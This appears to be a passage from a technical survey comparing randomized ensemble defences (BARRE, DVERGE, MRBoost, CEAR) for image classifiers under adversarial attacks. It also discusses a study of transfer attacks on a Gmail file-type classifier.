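| BARRE | 39.82% | 47.35% | 7.53 points |

BARRE's models are on average 2.3 points weaker than independently trained ones, but the gap is 3.8 points larger, which more than makes up for it. The models still share most of their weaknesses. When each model is attacked separately, an average of 3.0 of the five misclassify each image, and a single perturbation aimed at the whole pool still fools 2.6. If the models' weaknesses did not overlap at all, the pool could come much closer to its 76.28% accuracy on unaltered images.

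The stronger argument for BARRE is that it needs less computation. With four ResNet-20s, a BARRE pool had 46.44% accuracy and needed 81 million arithmetic operations per answer. An averaging ensemble of four MRBoost models had 46.34% accuracy and needed 324 million. With MobileNetV1 and ResNet-18, the two methods were within 0.02 percentage points of each other, and BARRE again needed a quarter of the operations. With only two or three models, the averaging ensemble was 0.2 to 0.7 points more accurate.

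The pool of five small ResNet-20s trained with BARRE also did better than one larger network, with 47.35% accuracy compared with 46.22% for a single MobileNetV1, which needs 312 million operations. The pool saves computation only when answering queries. Training takes longer because each new model trains against the whole pool. If calculating gradients for the attacks takes up most of the computation, training five models with BARRE takes about 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 units, compared with 5 for training them independently.

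### The 2025 comparison of pools

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues compared pools from all these methods under three attacks. They took most of the models from public collections and trained the MRBoost pools themselves. They ran the lattice climber for 50 iterations, ARC for up to 200, and the expected-loss attack for up to 500 with five restarts, so that the lattice climber had no advantage in computation. The table gives expected accuracy for pools of five ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity budget of 0.03.

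| Training method | Unaltered images | Expected-loss attack | ARC | Lattice climber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| ADP | 88.8% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| GAL | 88.7% | 11.5% | 9.4% | 7.1% |
| DVERGE | 89.9% | 35.3% | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Adversarial training | 77.9% | 47.2% | 49.2% | 42.7% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 84.0% | 42.2% | 44.6% | 39.9% |
| MRBoost | 73.7% | 46.3% | 46.7% | 41.5% |
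| BARRE | 76.3% | 50.6% | 49.9% | 46.1% |

Without adversarial training, no method kept more than 7.1% accuracy. A tester who used only the expected-loss attack would find the DVERGE pool fairly robust, but its true accuracy under attack is at most 6.0%. GAL's original tests used transfer attacks, which left 50.0% accuracy at the same budget. Attacks with access to the models do far more damage, though the ensemble in the original tests averaged its outputs.

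The expected-loss attack is the strongest of the three against ADP. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues suggest this is because ADP does nothing to separate the models' gradients, so an attack on their average loss can fool them all at once. An ADP pool is little better than an undefended one here.

Separating weaknesses does help against smaller perturbations. With a budget of 0.01, DVERGE kept 42.1% accuracy under the most effective attack, while the undefended pool kept 2.7%. A larger budget gives the attacker more perturbations to choose from, and more of them fool several models. Even at 0.01, the adversarially trained pool was more accurate than DVERGE, at 65.2%.

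Combining DVERGE with adversarial training gives a more useful trade-off. At the larger budget, the combined pool is 2.8 points less accurate under the lattice climber attack than the pool with adversarial training alone, but 6.1 points more accurate on unaltered images. At the smaller budget, it is also more accurate under attack, at 70.2%.

Pool size matters more for DVERGE than for adversarial training. Against the lattice climber at a budget of 0.03, pools of three, five and eight DVERGE models had 1.9%, 6.0% and 15.0% accuracy. Adversarially trained pools of the same sizes had 42.4%, 42.7% and 44.3%. Some of the increase for eight models may be due to weaker attacks, because the lattice climber missed many successful perturbations against the GAL pool of eight.

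Neither Gnecco Heredia and colleagues nor Dbouk and Shanbhag report best-model accuracy, the share of images that at least one model classifies correctly under attack, but it must be at least as high as expected accuracy. When five models are equally likely to be drawn, it is also at most five times expected accuracy, because each such image adds at least 1/5 to the expected number of correct classifications. Under the lattice climber attack, best-model accuracy is therefore between 6% and 30% for the DVERGE pool. For the BARRE pool, expected accuracy gives only a lower limit of 46.1%.

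### Does a pool beat one model?

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conclude that a pool's robustness depends largely on its individual models and often matches that of a single model. Their example compares the ResNet-20 pool in Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 paper with the single ResNet-20 in the 2022 paper. The pool had 47.35% accuracy under ARC. The single model had 45.66% under PGD and 42.36% under ARC, so the pool leads by 1.69 or 4.99 points, depending on which figure is used. In the 2023 paper's own comparison, which uses ARC for both, the pool leads by 5.36 points.

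Results for the same pool can differ between papers. The BARRE pool has 47.35% accuracy under ARC in the 2023 paper and 49.9% in the 2025 comparison. The 2025 comparison used a budget of 0.03, slightly smaller than the 2023 budget of 8/255 (about 0.0314). Between budgets of 0.01 and 0.03, the pool loses about 1 point of accuracy per 0.001 increase, so the difference in budget explains about 1.3 points. Dbouk and Shanbhag also attacked the models in random order, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points compared with the original ARC. If the 2025 tests used the original order, these two changes explain most of the difference.

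The same adjustment gives a rough estimate of BARRE's actual gain. The lattice climber reduced the pool's accuracy to 46.1% at a budget of 0.03, or about 44.7% at 8/255. That is about 2.7 points above the single model's 41.99% under ARC, roughly half of the original advantage. The single model might also do worse under the lattice climber, which is PGD with the reverse hinge loss when used against one model. A fair test would run the same attacks at the same budget on the pool and on each of its models alone, but the 2025 comparison has no results for single models.

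The conclusion is a little too pessimistic about BARRE, but it is right that the robustness of each classifier matters most. A single adversarially trained ResNet-20 keeps about 42% accuracy under attack, and the best method for training a randomized ensemble adds perhaps 3 to 5 points.

### Different models for different users

*What's in the box?!* proposes giving each user one model from a set. This requires that attacks transfer poorly between the models, but no model has to be robust on its own.

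The method adds a direct penalty on transfer to the classification and angle losses. For each pair of models, it moves the input along model j's gradient and penalizes any increase in model i's loss:

max( Lᵢ(x + ε∇Lⱼ) − Lᵢ(x), 0 ).

Another version of the penalty imitates l-infinity attacks by replacing the gradient with a smooth approximation of its signs. With three models, perturbations made on one left the others with 21% accuracy when training used only the angle penalty, 85.9% when it used only the transfer penalties, and 96.2% when it used both. Training with every pair of models in each step became unstable at five models. Choosing three models at random for each step fixed this, and sets of up to eight kept at least 93.5% accuracy on unaltered images.

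The paper reports each model's accuracy on shared perturbations, so both measures can be calculated for its four models. The table assumes that a target user is equally likely to have any of them, and the best-model figure is for the whole test set.

| Models the attacker has | Expected accuracy | Best-model accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (model 0) | 70.2% | 95.8% | 25.6 points |
| Two (models 0 and 1) | 46.7% | 95.9% | 49.2 points |
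| Three (models 0, 1 and 2) | 24.2% | 96.9% | 72.7 points |
| All four | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0 points |

The gap grows with each model the attacker obtains, then disappears once the attacker has them all. As with the DVERGE pool, low transfer between the models does not protect them from an attacker who knows every model.

The set's protection depends on how hard it is to collect all the models. If the developer distributes four models equally often, an attacker who buys copies at random will need about 8 on average to get all four. With eight models, the attacker will need about 22. That may be enough to protect an expensive device, but not an app that anyone can download repeatedly. The developer could also release new models over time, replacing any that attackers have learned to fool.

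### Attacking through retrained copies

An attacker who can train similar models may not need the deployed ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied a classifier that identifies file types in Gmail and sends each attachment to a suitable malware scanner. They tested attacks on 1,130 files, ten from each of 113 types.

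Attackers with direct access to the model succeeded 90% of the time. Attackers who developed their attacks on a copy retrained with a different random seed succeeded 35% of the time when they changed ten bytes per file. But those who trained more copies and looked for changes that fooled all of them succeeded almost as often as attackers with direct access. Nasr and colleagues also tried changing the network's design, the parts of the file it reads and the similarity of its gradients to those of the public model. Each change made transfer harder at first, but attackers could largely overcome it by training more copies.

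This result is a reason not to rely on random starting points to give a pool's models different weaknesses. Models trained on similar data are alike enough that an attacker can learn what will fool a new one by studying many others. However, the classifier was not adversarially trained, and the attackers limited how many bytes they changed, so the percentages do not apply directly to image pools. The study also measures attack success against one target model at a time, so it does not give a best-model accuracy for a pool.

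A difference that the attacker could not reproduce worked better. The deployed version scrambles its input using one round of a standard encryption algorithm with a secret key before passing it to the network. An attacker with 512 copies trained on other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Each model in a pool could have its own key, but this would help only while the keys stayed secret, so it would not protect against the white-box attacker that most tests of randomized ensembles assume.

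### Why certificates for a vote do not cover a draw

A certificate from *CEAR* covers only the combined answer of its five networks. If the ensemble returns a label on at least a share P of an image's noisy copies, with P above one half, no perturbation with an l2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(P)

can change the final answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and P = 0.9, the radius R is 0.64.

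On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the best version of CEAR certified correct answers for 51% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 37% for a single smoothed network, though neither figure is a best-model accuracy.

A certified vote can be right even when every network in it is wrong. In the ADP example, each of the three networks favours a different wrong label. If each network's outputs stay the same on every noisy copy, the averaged answer can receive a certificate, although a network drawn at random is always wrong. With only two labels, the average can be right only if at least one network is right, but a random draw may still do badly. If one of five networks gives the correct label a probability of 1 and the other four give it 0.45, the average is 0.56, but a random draw is right only 20% of the time.

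CEAR also tests how well attacks on one network transfer to the rest. On CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 0.03, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time across the ensemble, compared with 60.1% for an earlier smoothed ensemble. These attacks did not target the networks jointly.

Certifying each network separately would give a guarantee for a random draw and keep the draw's saving in computation. In CEAR's tests on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, a single smoothed network took 33 seconds, while CEAR took 162 to 171 seconds. However, the defender would have to accept the lower certified accuracy of individual networks.
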